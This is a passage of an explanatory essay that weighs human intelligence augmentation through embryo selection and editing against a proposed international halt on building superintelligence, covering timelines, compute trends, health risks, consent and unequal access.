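If augmentation would take longer than building superintelligence, its supporters can still try to delay superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to its development and favour using the time for human augmentation. They think present researchers are very unlikely to make a superintelligence safe at the first attempt. Much more intelligent people might solve the problem, or at least recognise when a proposed solution would fail. Augmented people would also start with human motives, whereas asking AI to solve the problem means trusting the kind of system whose motives are in doubt.

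On this plan, augmented people only have to become good enough to build safe AI systems, which is much easier than matching the systems that would otherwise exist. Modest gains are therefore more relevant than a comparison with superintelligence suggests, especially if they go to people who would have been exceptional anyway. A gain of 34 points would raise an average person's IQ to 134, a level that more than one person in a hundred already reaches. The same gain would raise an IQ of 145 to 179, which is rarer than one in ten million.

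The halt would have to last a very long time, though, because embryo selection needs about 25 years, and iterated selection would add the time needed to develop the technology and produce the laboratory generations. Governments would have to keep rivals from cheating throughout, which would become harder as hardware and algorithms improved. Even if gains in training efficiency slowed to one doubling every two years, the computation needed to build a given system would fall about a thousandfold in 20 years. A halt might therefore have to cover research on algorithms as well as large training runs. Methods for adults could shorten the wait, but they have the least evidence of raising intelligence at all.

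Augmentation has its own dangers. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the group behind the Karavani study, warns that selecting for IQ could unintentionally raise the risk of anorexia and autism, which are genetically correlated with IQ. Errors in edited embryos could pass to later generations, and the children can't consent to the experiment. More intelligent people might also choose to build AI faster. A higher IQ doesn't make a person careful, and the world could be worse off if a halt ended with thousands of brilliant but reckless AI researchers.

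The benefits would be unequal too. IVF is expensive, and Carmi Lab notes that scores for height and IQ work considerably worse in populations without European ancestry. Live Science (2026) reports that the United States has no agreed standard of accuracy for embryo selection, while Britain, Germany and France prohibit selection by polygenic score. Emily Merchant, in an article from UC Davis, is less worried about a genetic divide because the scores predict so little. A score for educational attainment explains about 15 per cent of the differences among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 per cent among siblings, the relevant comparison for embryos. If she is right, the method is too weak to divide society, but also too weak to produce the researchers that a halt would be waiting for. A much stronger method would solve the second problem but make unequal access far more serious.
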